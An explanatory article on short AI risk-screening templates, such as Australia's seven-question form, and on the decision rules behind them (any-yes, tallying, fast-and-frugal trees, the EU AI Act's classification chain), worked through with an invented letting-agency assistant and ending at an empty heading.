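# Short AI Risk Templates for Non-Experts: When They Help and When They Hide Danger

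## What a short AI risk template is and what counts as helping

A short AI risk template is a form or checklist that turns a few answers about a planned use of artificial intelligence into a recommendation, usually to go ahead or to get a closer review first. Governments, industry bodies and firms write these forms for people who know their own trade well but may know very little about AI. A typical template is a few pages long and doesn't require testing the system.

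Most people who fill in these templates are deployers. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the Australian government's advice to organisations taking up AI, defines a deployer as any person or body that relies on an AI system to supply goods or services. A developer builds the system. One firm can be both, but a small business typically buys a finished product and can't see how it works inside.

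Organisations sort their AI systems because close scrutiny takes a lot of resources and most systems do not need it. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews the proposed ways of sorting and identifies three. A switch separates what counts as AI from what does not, a ladder ranks systems by the risk they pose, and a matrix describes each system along several dimensions, such as its context and its input data. The paper argues that a good classification is fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. Most short templates are ladders with very few rungs, which makes them simple, but it is harder to establish that they are fit for their purpose.

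### The Australian screening questions

One real form is the National AI Centre's *AI screening tool* (2025), which the Centre published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026 as *AI screening questions*. Both versions contain the same seven yes/no questions. In paraphrase:

1. Does the system handle personal, sensitive or confidential information, whether in training, in operation or as input? Customer data, health records and company secrets all count.
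2. Does it deal directly with end users, with a good deal of freedom in how it responds and no meaningful human oversight? A chatbot that composes its own replies to customers is an example.
3. Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people find it hard to keep control and step in? Examples include software agents that carry out actions across several other systems.
4. Does it make or support decisions affecting people in vulnerable circumstances, marginalised groups or populations that may be underrepresented? The examples include children, elderly people, people with disabilities and people on low incomes.
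5. Does it operate in a regulated area, or could it have legal effects on individuals, as in loan approvals or decisions about eligibility?
6. Would the harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest, reverse or make good?
7. Is it designed for many purposes, or easy to adapt beyond its intended use through loosely controlled interfaces? Systems based on general-purpose language models are an example.

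If every answer is no, the Centre tells the organisation to continue with its standard procedures for adopting AI and to consult its own AI policy. If any answer is yes, the Centre recommends a conversation with senior leadership or a governance committee before detailed planning. It describes the form as a quick step before a comprehensive risk assessment, "but not instead of one". The *Guidance* sets out that much larger assessment, in which the assessor estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, reviews the legal and commercial exposure, traces how the system could cause the harm, compares the result with criteria fixed in advance, and considers the consequences of not deploying the system.

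The Centre also gives two examples of systems that need different levels of attention, one that decides customer complaints and issues refunds by itself and a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings. The seven questions do not distinguish them well, because both would go to senior leadership under a literal reading of the form. A booking chatbot collects names and phone numbers, so the answer to question 1 is yes, and if it runs on a general-purpose language model, the answer to question 7 is also yes.

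Other templates leave the deployer less discretion after it answers the questions. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* describes one for state agencies in which 16 answers automatically generate a risk level and a list of mandatory actions, so an agency cannot decide for itself that nothing further is needed.

### A letting agency fills in the form

For example, a letting agency with ten staff, which manages rented homes for landlords, might want an assistant to read about 100 tenant messages a day, answer them and book repairs. The assistant would be based on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language.

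The agency is invented, but products like this are on sale. *Property software firm adds AI tools for admin tasks* (Loc, 2026) reports that the software provider Veco has released AI features for UK letting agents, including one for repair reporting. *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers* (Loc, 2026) describes an out-of-hours phone line on which an AI takes repair calls for housing associations and councils, gives safety advice and forwards reports to on-call teams within seconds. Not all tenants welcome the change. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) features an American renter who just wants help from a human.

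The owner of the agency works through the seven questions. The assistant will see tenants' names and addresses, so the answer to question 1 is yes. It will write its own replies, so the answer to question 2 is also yes unless somebody reads them before they go out. It runs on a general-purpose model, so the answer to question 7 is yes. The other four questions take more thought. Some of the tenants are elderly or poor, and the order in which the assistant books repairs affects them. Landlords have legal duties to make certain repairs, though whether booking a plumber has "legal effects" is debatable. Double-booking a plumber is easy to put right, but filing a gas leak as a routine boiler complaint may not be.

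The recommendation is therefore to consult senior leadership, who in a firm of ten may well be the person filling in the form.

### Sorting, reminding and recording

One way the form could help the owner is by sorting her assistant into the group that needs a closer look. The form's publishers stress this use most. The AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments*, which accepts that a simple checklist is sometimes enough, likewise gives the goal as "to triage rather than block AI systems".

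The template can also remind her of risks she has missed. Perhaps she had not thought about gas leaks until she reached the question about irreversible harm, and she now has every message that mentions gas sent straight to a member of staff. She gets this benefit whichever box she ticks, so a template that classifies risk badly may still be worth the ten minutes it takes. The National AI Centre also suggests keeping the answers as a record, to explain to auditors or leadership why one system received more attention than another. That is useful, but a completed form does not show whether the approval was sound.

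Sorting is the easiest of these jobs to get demonstrably wrong, because it is a prediction. Psychologists describe such predictions in terms that go back to Egon Brunswik's work on perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that in Brunswik's "lens model", an organism uses observable cues to infer a feature of the world that it cannot observe directly, and some cues carry more information about that feature than others within a particular environment. For an AI template, the cues are the things the questions cover, such as whether the system handles personal data. The feature to be inferred, called the criterion, is whether the deployment will cause serious harm, which nobody can observe on the day the owner fills in the form.

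If 50 of 1,000 planned deployments would cause serious harm, the base rate, meaning the share of all deployments that are dangerous, is 5%. A dangerous deployment is a hit if the template flags it and a miss if the template passes it. A harmless deployment that the template flags is a false alarm. The deployer loses time and consultants' fees to a false alarm, while the tenants suffer most of the harm from a miss.

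### Two environments

Brunswik's qualification "within a particular environment" could refer to two environments here. One is the population of deployments that the template sorts, which includes the letting assistant, the restaurant chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants, and thousands more. The other is the conditions in which a single system runs once somebody has approved it. For the letting assistant, these include the tenants, the housing stock, the weather, the contractors' calendars and messages sent at two in the morning. The owner decides once whether to deploy the assistant, which then handles about 36,500 messages a year if tenants write every day.

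A cue can be informative about the population but of little use for predicting what will happen in the owner's own agency in February. Much depends on the conditions in which the AI runs, even when the software is identical. The National AI Centre describes a chatbot that answers simple questions in business hours, when a staff member can monitor it, as a low-risk use of AI, but says the risks grow if it operates around the clock without oversight and takes on harder questions.

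### Risk, uncertainty and ecological rationality

In the *Guidance*, as in most official documents, "risk" means the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. Economists and decision theorists also use the word more narrowly. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) follows the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved "risk" for situations where the probabilities are known, either by design, as in a lottery, or from long-run frequencies. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown, and often so are some of the possible outcomes. Gigerenzer illustrates the difference with a roulette wheel numbered from 1 to 36 in Social Science Space's *Gerd Gigerenzer on Decision Making* (2022). A gambler knows every possible result, but "under uncertainty, 37 can happen", meaning a result that isn't on the wheel.

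Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, set a similar limit on his own work. His axioms apply to what he called small worlds, where the decision-maker can list every possible future state and every consequence of acting in it. Even planning a picnic is too open-ended to qualify. The letting agency faces both kinds of situation. After a few months of logs, the owner could estimate how often the assistant double-books a contractor, which is risk in Knight's sense. She has no comparable figure for how it will respond when a flood brings in messages of a kind it has never received.

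When the best answer is too hard to calculate, people use heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore part of the available information. Gigerenzer's example is a politician who wants the shortest tour of 50 cities. There are about 3 × 10⁶² possible routes, too many for any computer to check, but always going to the nearest unvisited city gives an adequate one. Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. To defend a heuristic on these grounds, one has to state the rule exactly and analyze the environment it exploits. A template is a written heuristic and should be judged the same way, so its shortness counts neither for it nor against it.

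### The argument for short templates

The case for giving such forms to non-experts has four premises:

1. In some environments a short rule sorts cases about as well as a fuller assessment.
2. AI deployments form such an environment.
3. Non-experts can answer the questions correctly.
4. What they would do without the form is worse.

So the form improves their decisions.

The first premise is a claim about rules in general, and research from outside AI can support it. The second does not follow from the first. It has to hold for both environments, which means that deployments must be sortable by a few visible features, and that an approved system must keep behaving roughly as those features led the deployer to expect. The third is less trivial than it looks, because to answer question 2 the owner has to decide whether, for example, glancing at ten replies each Friday counts as "meaningful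 human oversight". The conclusion is about decisions, so a flag that nobody acts on does not support it.

The premises also use two different yardsticks. The first two compare the form with a fuller assessment, the fourth with whatever the deployer would have done anyway. A form could fall well short of an expert and still improve matters. How far the verdict depends on the comparison is easiest to see with numbers, here invented ones for the same 1,000 deployments:

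| Who decides | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every deployment goes ahead | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| The deployer's unaided judgement | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| The short template | 45 | 5 | 355 |
| An expert making a fuller assessment | 47 | 3 | 95 |

Compared with no assessment, the template produces 400 reviews and catches 45 dangerous deployments, or about nine reviews per catch. If a review costs £500 and reliably prevents the harm, the template pays for itself once the average harm exceeds roughly £4,400. Compared with unaided judgement, it adds 250 reviews and catches only 15 more dangerous deployments, or about 17 reviews per extra catch, which raises the threshold to about £8,300. The template nearly matches the expert on misses but raises far more false alarms. It still has an advantage because an expert has to study all 1,000 cases, and most deployers cannot get one.

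Surveys give some idea of which row describes small firms now. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of small and medium-sized Australian businesses were using AI between December 2025 and February 2026, and that about half of the users checked its output before it affected customers. Of the nearly 250 organisations that chose to assess themselves for Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and declining performance in a live system, and 21% offered any recourse to members of the public whom the system harmed. *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (Vido, 2026) cites a survey by the software company MYOB in which 85% of small and medium-sized firms had no formal AI policy. That figure matters for the Australian form, which sends a deployer who answers no to everything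 back to such a policy, or to a template for writing one.

Given these figures, "nobody decides" is a realistic baseline for many firms. The figures do not show that firms without a form decide badly, because the surveys did not record which deployments went wrong, and a careful owner can turn down a dangerous product without a policy or a monitoring process. The right comparison also depends on who is using it. A housing regulator deciding whether to accept completed forms in place of fuller assessments should compare the form with an expert's assessment. The owner of the letting agency would never have hired an expert, so she should compare the seven-question form with her own unaided judgement.

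## The decision rules inside templates

The owner of the letting agency now has seven answers but still needs a way to turn them into a recommendation. Seven yes/no questions allow 128 different sets of answers, and every template needs a decision rule to sort these into "go ahead" and "get a closer review". Two forms with identical questions but different rules can therefore lead to opposite recommendations for the same assistant. Some designers print the rule in one line under the questions, as the National AI Centre does, and others build it into a spreadsheet.

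To compare rules, suppose the owner settles her four doubtful questions. She answers no to question 3, on human control, because staff can cancel any booking. She answers no to question 4 because the assistant gives out repair slots in the order messages arrive, which she doesn't regard as a decision about vulnerable people. She also answers no to question 5, on legal effects, but yes to question 6, on harm that is hard to reverse, because of the gas leaks. She had already answered yes to questions 1, 2 and 7 (personal data, freedom to respond and a general-purpose model), so she has four yeses and three noes. A colleague could reasonably dispute two of the noes.

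### One yes is enough

The Australian form uses an any-yes rule, under which a single yes sends the deployment for closer review. The owner answered yes to four questions, so the letting assistant goes to review, and it would still go if she changed any three of those answers to no.

The rule makes it hard for a dangerous deployment to slip through, since it would have to get a no on every question. But harmless deployments rarely manage that either. Suppose that each question gets a yes for 20% of harmless deployments and that the answers are independent, so a yes to one question doesn't change the chance of a yes to another. A harmless deployment then passes all seven with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%, and the form flags the other 79%. In the invented population of 1,000 deployments, of which 950 are harmless, the form would raise 751 false alarms, compared with 355 for the short template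 in the earlier table. An any-yes form with seven independent questions could match the lower figure only if each question got a yes for about 6.5% of harmless deployments.

Real answers are not independent. For example, a chatbot that handles customer data usually talks to customers as well. If the same 20% of harmless deployments got a "yes" on every question, the form would flag only that 20%. If the "yes" answers overlapped as little as possible, it would flag all 950, because seven times 20% is more than 100%. The 79% lies between these extremes. The Centre gives no figures to show where its own form falls.

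Under this rule, an extra question can add flags but never remove one. The Centre invites organisations to adapt the form, and suggests that healthcare organisations might include wording about human health outcomes. If they do this by adding an eighth question with the same 20% rate, the share of harmless deployments flagged rises from 79% to 83%. If a committee adds a question after every incident, the form will eventually flag almost every deployment.

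### Questions that no longer separate cases

The Centre's restaurant-booking chatbot would go to review because it gets a yes to question 1 and probably to question 7. It also gets a yes to question 2 if it writes its own replies. Yet the Centre recommends screening partly to stop governance processes from "being overwhelmed by less important use cases", and it gives this chatbot as an example of such a use case.

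The form's cautious first step makes sense when the next step is quick. A flagged system only "may need" more oversight, and the conversation that follows might take five minutes for a booking chatbot. But senior leaders must then sort the flagged systems, and the form gives them no rule for doing so. The Centre also wants screening to identify uses that require higher approval, uses that need extra attention and uses that pose unacceptable risk, but a yes on the form produces the same advice for all three.

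Question 7, which asks whether a system runs on a general-purpose model, causes much of the trouble. A question separates dangerous deployments from harmless ones only if people answer it differently for each. A yes set a product apart when few products ran on general-purpose models, but now nearly every assistant that reads and writes ordinary language runs on one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployments are dangerous, and the answer is yes for 98% of those and 95% of the harmless ones. Then 49 dangerous and about 903 harmless deployments get a yes, which raises the probability of serious harm from 5% to 5.1%. A no is more informative because it lowers the probability to about 2%, but fewer than one deployment in 20 gets one.

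In a longer assessment, such a question would only take up space. Under an any-yes rule, it flags 95% of harmless deployments on its own, so the other six questions have almost no effect on their results. The fix is to rewrite the question so that answers vary again. Question 7 could ask whether users can get the system to do anything beyond its intended job, and question 1 could ask about information whose disclosure would seriously harm someone. A booking chatbot with tight controls would then get a no on both.

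### Counting and weighing the answers

A designer can also keep the questions and change the rule. Tallying counts the yes answers and puts a case in the target category if the total reaches a cut-off, *k* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022, *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*). The any-yes rule is tallying with *k* = 1.

Their example is the "Keys to the White House", 13 true/false statements that the historian Allan Lichtman uses to forecast American presidential elections. The statements cover topics such as economic growth and scandals. If eight or more favour the party in power, the model predicts that party will win. Wang and colleagues count nine correct predictions in the ten elections from 1984 to 2020. Lichtman's next forecast, a win for Kamala Harris in 2024, was wrong.

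The choice of *k* matters a lot. The table keeps the 20% yes rate per question for harmless deployments and assumes a 60% rate for dangerous ones. It again treats the answers as independent.

| Yes answers needed for a review | Hits (of 50) | Misses | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-yes) | 50 | 0 | 751 |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 402 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 141 |
| 4 | 36 | 14 | 32 |
| 5 | 21 | 29 | 4 |

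Raising the cut-off from one to three removes 610 false alarms and adds about five misses. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a miss does, which can't be determined from the answers.

The letting assistant has four yeses, so it goes to review if the cut-off is four and passes if the cut-off is five. The booking chatbot has at most three. The Centre's contrasting example, the complaints and refund system, plausibly has four, because it handles customer data, replies freely, acts at scale and may well run on a general-purpose model. A cut-off of four therefore sorts the two examples as the Centre intends. Tallying also works better when a question no longer separates cases. If every system gets a yes on question 7, every total rises by one, and the designers can correct for that by raising the cut-off by one.

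Tallying is weak because an answer to one question can offset an answer to an unrelated one. If the supplier replaces the general-purpose model with a narrower one, the assistant's total drops to three and it passes, even though it can still file a gas leak as a boiler complaint.

A weighted sum addresses this by letting some questions count for more. Each question *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, its answer *xᵢ* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the template refers the deployment if

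*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇*x*₇ ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the cut-off. A designer might give a weight of 4 to irreversible harm and to loss of control, 2 to questions 2, 4 and 5, and 1 to personal data and to general-purpose design. With a cut-off of 7 out of a possible 16, the letting assistant scores 8 and goes to review. It still does so with the narrower model, which brings the score down to 7. The booking chatbot scores 4 and passes.

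These weights are invented, and a real designer would have to justify each of them. Tallying requires only a cut-off, while a weighted sum of seven questions also requires seven weights. Designers without data on past accidents will be guessing at most of these numbers, and dropping the weights often reduces accuracy less than one would expect. Scores are also harder to read. An owner who learns that her assistant scored 8 out of 16 can't tell from the number that gas leaks were the main reason. Risk matrices, which combine a likelihood rating with an impact rating, have the same drawback.

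### The heart-attack tree

Doctors who admit a heart-attack patient have to decide quickly whether the patient is at high risk and needs the most intensive care. Gigerenzer and Todd, in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, describe a medical centre in San Diego that measured as many as 19 cues on admission. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed a tree that uses at most three of them:

1. Is the patient's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, below 91? If so, the patient is at high risk, and the questions end. If not, go on.
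2. Is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the patient is at low risk, and the questions end. If so, go on.
3. Does the patient have sinus tachycardia, an unusually fast heartbeat? If so, the risk is high. If not, it is low.

The tree classifies a patient of 55 with a blood pressure of 120 after two questions, so the doctor doesn't need to consider the heart rhythm. It also doesn't distinguish a patient of 63 from one of 90. Gigerenzer and Todd report that it still classified patients more accurately than some quite complex statistical methods. Wang and colleagues report that a similar tree, which Green and Mehr developed for hospitals in Michigan, predicted actual heart attacks better than both the doctors' judgement and logistic regression, a standard statistical method. These results show that a short rule can do well when researchers can check it against patients' outcomes. The National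 AI Centre cites no comparable records for its seven questions.

Both are fast-and-frugal trees. In Wang and colleagues' definition, such a tree has *m* questions in a fixed order and *m* + 1 exits. At each question before the last, one answer ends the decision and the other leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question end the decision. Tallying needs all the answers, or at least enough to settle the total. Stopping early saves little time when the questions are seven boxes on a form, but it helps if answering one of them honestly would take an afternoon with a gas engineer.

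### How exits trade misses against false alarms

For every question except the last, the designer chooses which answer ends the decision. Either a worrying answer leads straight to review, or a reassuring answer leads straight to approval. A template with *m* questions therefore has 2^(*m*−1) possible exit patterns, which means four patterns for three questions and 64 for seven.

Changing one exit in a tree can change which errors it makes. In the heart-attack tree, the second question classifies anyone under 62.5 with adequate blood pressure as low risk. If that question instead sent everyone over 62.5 to intensive care, the tree would miss fewer patients in danger but admit more older patients who did not need to be there.

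The same thing happens with a three-question tree for AI deployments. Its questions cover irreversible harm, loss of control and freedom to respond without oversight, in that order (questions 6, 3 and 2 of the Australian form). The rates are again 60% for dangerous deployments and 20% for harmless ones. The answers are yes, no, yes for the letting assistant; no, yes, yes for the refund system; and no, no, yes for the booking chatbot.

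| Exit at the first question | Exit at the second question | Misses (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Systems referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: review | Yes: review | 3 | 464 | All three |
| Yes: review | No: go ahead | 13 | 220 | Letting assistant, refund system |
| No: go ahead | Yes: review | 25 | 68 | Letting assistant |
| No: go ahead | No: go ahead | 39 | 8 | None |

The top row is an any-yes rule, the most cautious pattern possible for a given set of questions, and the bottom row requires a yes to all three. The heart-attack tree has the pattern in the second row, which is also the only one of the four that refers the letting assistant and the refund system but passes the booking chatbot. This is weak evidence for the pattern, because with four to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits three cases.

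Wang and colleagues connect these patterns to signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise when the evidence overlaps. An observer who sounds the alarm on slight evidence will miss little but raise many false alarms, and one who waits for strong evidence will do the reverse. The first is called "liberal" and the second "conservative", which can confuse readers who would call the first cautious. Luan and colleagues proved in 2011 that, other things being equal, a tree whose alarm exits come earlier is always more liberal than one whose alarm exits come later. In their simulations, liberal trees gave better results when misses did more harm than false alarms, and conservative trees did better in the opposite case.

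An exit pattern therefore implies a judgement about costs, even if nobody has stated one. Suppose again that a review costs £500 and reliably prevents the harm. Moving from the third row to the second adds 164 reviews and 12 hits, or about £6,800 per extra hit. Moving from the second row to the top adds 253 reviews and about 10 hits, or roughly £13,200 per extra hit. The second row is therefore the best of the four if the average harm is £10,000, but the top row, any-yes, is best if it is £50,000.

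False alarms can do serious harm. Wang and colleagues describe a tree for soldiers at a checkpoint deciding whether an approaching vehicle carries a suicide attacker, where a false alarm can kill a civilian. Researchers estimated from reports of 1,060 incidents in Afghanistan that the tree could have cut the 204 civilian casualties by more than 60%. Wang and colleagues also describe a model of how London magistrates decide on bail, which follows the any-yes pattern. In the model, magistrates grant bail only if none of three cues counts against the defendant, so a false alarm can put someone who could safely have gone free under curfew or in a cell.

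Each of the four trees can also be written as a weighted sum. If the three AI questions have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the cut-offs for the trees are 1, 3, 5 and 7, from the top row to the bottom. Weights like these are noncompensatory because each exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, so no combination of later answers can outweigh an earlier one. The practical difference is that someone who follows the tree can see which question decided the result.

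### The EU AI Act as a chain of questions

The European Union's AI Act is binding law rather than a short template, but it too has to sort systems by means of questions. It attaches different duties to different levels of risk, which the European Commission presents as a pyramid with unacceptable risk at the top, followed by high, limited and minimal risk. The pyramid ranks the levels without showing how a system ends up in one of them. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, redraws the classification as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final level. In simplified form:

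1. Does the system fall within the list of prohibited practices? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does an exception apply? If not, the Act bans the system. If the exception exists because the benefits outweigh a risk that is still excessive, the system is high-risk. If it exists because the excessive risk is absent, go to question 3.
3. Is the system a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, and does that product need a third-party assessment? If both are true, the system is high-risk.
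4. Does its use appear on a list of critical uses, such as recruitment or university admissions? If not, it is minimal-risk.
5. Does it pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it is "non-high-risk", a level that the pyramid leaves out.

The order of the questions affects the result. Question 3 has to come before question 5 because a regulated product can't avoid high-risk status by showing that its risk is insignificant. For an AI that decides who gets into a university, the answer is no at questions 1 and 3 and yes at question 4, so its level depends on question 5. The diagram leaves out the pyramid's "limited risk" level because the transparency duties behind it, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, apply to systems at any level.

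The diagram's exits trade misses against false alarms, as those of a fast-and-frugal tree do. It isn't strictly such a tree, because neither answer to question 1 ends the decision and there are four outcomes. At question 4, a system whose use is not on the list is labelled minimal-risk before anyone asks how dangerous it is. Gil Gasiola regards this as a significant loophole, since the Act has no route for reclassifying a minimal-risk system that poses significant risks in a particular use. The legal definition of AI is broad, and imposing the full duties on everything it covers would burden many harmless systems. Lawmakers therefore relied on lists, accepting some misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

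The Act has changed since Gil Gasiola drew the diagram. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, adds two prohibitions at question 1, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. At question 3, software used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Providers who rely on the exemption at question 5 must still document their assessment and register the system, though the registration entry is now shorter. The amended classification rules still contain no question that would catch a dangerous system missing from the lists.

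Most of the high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and still illustrates the law with a pyramid.

Answering some of the questions also takes a lawyer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for both routes to high-risk status but state that these are not exhaustive. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that the questions can also end just before question 5, because a system on the list that profiles people, as EU data protection law defines profiling, is always high-risk and can't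 use the exemption.

If the letting agency were in Dublin, its assistant would probably count as minimal-risk. It isn't a prohibited practice or part of a regulated product, and booking repairs for private tenants does not seem to be a listed use. A different task could change the result. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the draft guidelines treat an AI that prioritises applicants for social housing by their profiles as high-risk. The repair assistant's supplier would still have to ensure tenants know they are writing to a machine, under transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. But the chain ends at question 4, so nobody has to consider what happens if the assistant misfiles a gas leak. Question 6 of the Australian form covers that problem, although the form's any-yes rule would have sent the assistant to review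 anyway because it handles tenants' names and addresses.

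## When a rule that ignores information loses nothing

Every rule in the previous section ignores part of what the deployer wrote down. A tally ignores which questions got a yes, and a tree ignores every answer after the exit. The first premise of the argument for short templates is that ignoring this information does little harm in some environments. For certain patterns of answers, we can prove that it does no harm.

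Most of the research behind the premise concerns paired comparison. Someone sees two objects and has to pick the one with the higher value on the criterion, such as the house that will sell for more. The equivalent for AI is to say which of two deployments is more dangerous. The usual benchmark is a linear rule, which applies the weighted sum from the previous section to the differences between the two objects. Let Δ*xᵢ* be deployment A's answer to question *i* minus deployment B's, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The linear rule picks A as the more dangerous if

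*w*₁Δ*x*₁ + *w*₂Δ*x*₂ + … + *wₖ*Δ*xₖ* > 0,

picks B if the sum is below zero, and guesses if it is exactly zero. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, points out that nobody needs the exact weights to apply it. With two questions weighted 0.2 and 0.1, it is enough to know that both weights are positive and that one is twice the other. Often even less will do.

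There are two simple alternatives to the linear rule. A tally gives every question the same weight. A lexicographic rule goes through the questions in order of importance, stops at the first one where A and B have different answers, and picks the deployment with the yes, much as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter that differs.

This example uses the three questions from the previous section's tree, in the same order of importance, and adds a fourth invented system, a tool that reads gas safety certificates and tells the agency's staff which have expired.

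| Deployment | Irreversible harm | Loss of control | Freedom to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting assistant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refund system | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Booking chatbot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certificate reader | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Dominance and cumulative dominance

The letting assistant has a yes wherever the booking chatbot has one, plus a yes on irreversible harm. The differences are 1, 0 and 0, so the weighted sum is *w*₁, which is positive whatever the size of the weights. A dominates B if every term *wᵢ*Δ*xᵢ* is zero or more and at least one is positive. The linear rule, the tally and the lexicographic rule then all pick A, and the order of the questions makes no difference. The designers only need to make sure that a yes to each question points towards danger.

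Dominance also provides an easy check on any template. A form that passed the letting assistant but referred the booking chatbot on these three answers would be wrong whatever positive weights the answers were given.

The letting assistant and the refund system are harder to compare because each has a yes that the other lacks. Knowing which question matters more helps. Şimşek explains this with two piles of coins. The first has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the second has three, five and one. The first pile doesn't dominate the second, because the second has more fifty-cent coins. But the first has more coins worth a dollar (6 against 3), more worth at least fifty cents (10 against 8) and more in total (12 against 9). Someone who knew only the order of the coins' values could therefore tell that the first pile is worth more.

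A cumulatively dominates B if A's running total never falls behind B's and is ahead at least once. For the letting assistant the running totals are 1, 1 and 2, and for the refund system they are 0, 1 and 2, so the letting assistant cumulatively dominates. The linear rule must agree because its sum can be rewritten as

(*w*₁ − *w*₂)Δ*x*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)(Δ*x*₁ + Δ*x*₂) + *w*₃(Δ*x*₁ + Δ*x*₂ + Δ*x*₃).

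Each bracket holds a difference between the running totals, and the factor in front of it is zero or more if the weights fall from left to right. Here the differences are 1, 0 and 0, which leaves *w*₁ − *w*₂. The linear rule therefore rates the letting assistant as more dangerous if irreversible harm weighs even slightly more than loss of control. The lexicographic rule gives the same answer. The tally is tied at two yeses each, so the choice is a guess. Under cumulative dominance, such a tie is the only way tallying can differ from the linear rule.

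### Noncompensatory weights

Neither kind of dominance holds between the certificate reader and the refund system. Their running totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 2 respectively, so the refund system starts behind and finishes ahead. Which one scores higher depends on the weights. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the certificate reader scores 4 and the refund system scores 3. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the certificate reader scores 3 and the refund system scores 4.

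The lexicographic rule picks the certificate reader in both cases, so it is right about the first set of weights and wrong about the second. The first set is the noncompensatory one from the previous section, in which every weight satisfies

*wᵢ* > *wᵢ*₊₁ + *wᵢ*₊₂ + … + *wₖ*.

Şimşek's example uses the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The last three add up to 0.875, which is too little to outweigh the first, and the last two add up to 0.375, which is too little to outweigh the second. With such weights and yes/no answers, the lexicographic rule and the linear rule agree on every possible pair, so there is no need to read further answers after the first difference.

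The guarantee depends on the answers being yes or no. Suppose a form instead asked for scores between 0 and 1, and A scored 0.1 higher than B on a question with weight 1 but 0.9 lower on a question with weight 0.5. A would lead by 0.1 on the first question but trail by 0.35 overall. A form that grades answers from "low" to "very high" therefore provides less of this protection than a yes/no form.

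### How much can go wrong when only the order is known

A committee may agree on which question matters most and still argue over the weights. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) studies this situation, in which someone has to choose the best of several alternatives, each described by *k* attributes, knowing the order of the weights but not their size.

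They build on a 1985 result by Kirkwood and Sarin. If one alternative cumulatively dominates another, it scores at least as high under every set of weights that respects the order. The converse is also true, because the possible weights include (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and an alternative that scores at least as high under all three must have a running total at least as high at every step. The order of the weights alone therefore cannot settle any pair in which neither alternative cumulatively dominates the other.

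Baucells Alibés and his co-authors then proved that a lexicographic rule always chooses an alternative that cumulatively dominates all the others, if there is one. When there is none, they proved that the rule's choice falls short of the best alternative by at most (*k* − *r*)/*k*, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Here *r* is how many of the *k* attributes one can go through while at least one alternative's running totals have always been level with or ahead of all the others'.

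For the certificate reader and the refund system, *k* is 3 and *r* is 2, so a person who follows the lexicographic rule can be out by at most a third, which happens if all three questions deserve equal weight. Tallying has no such protection. It picks the refund system, which scores only 0.02 against the certificate reader's 0.98 if the true weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. This supports asking about irreversible harm first on an AI form and letting that answer decide, if the designers are sure that it matters most. The protection gets weaker as forms get longer. With seven yes/no questions, the bound can be as high as 5/7.

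Baucells Alibés and colleagues calculated how often cumulative dominance occurs among randomly generated alternatives. If each of *k* questions has an even chance of a yes and the answers are independent, the probability that one of two deployments simply dominates the other, or that the two are identical, is 2(¾)*ᵏ* − (½)*ᵏ*. This is 72% for three questions and 26% for seven. For cumulative dominance under the same assumptions, the figures are 97% and 78%. With seven questions, knowing their order of importance therefore settles three times as many pairs as knowing only which answer to each is better.

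The probabilities rise when the answers are positively correlated, that is, when a deployment with one yes tends to have others. Negative correlation was left for later work, but AI deployments could well show some of it. An organisation that knows a mistake would be irreversible may put a person in charge of every decision for that reason, so a yes on irreversible harm tends to come with a no on loss of control. Where deployers offset one danger with a safeguard against another, the answers conflict more often and simple dominance becomes rarer.

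### Fifty-one real datasets

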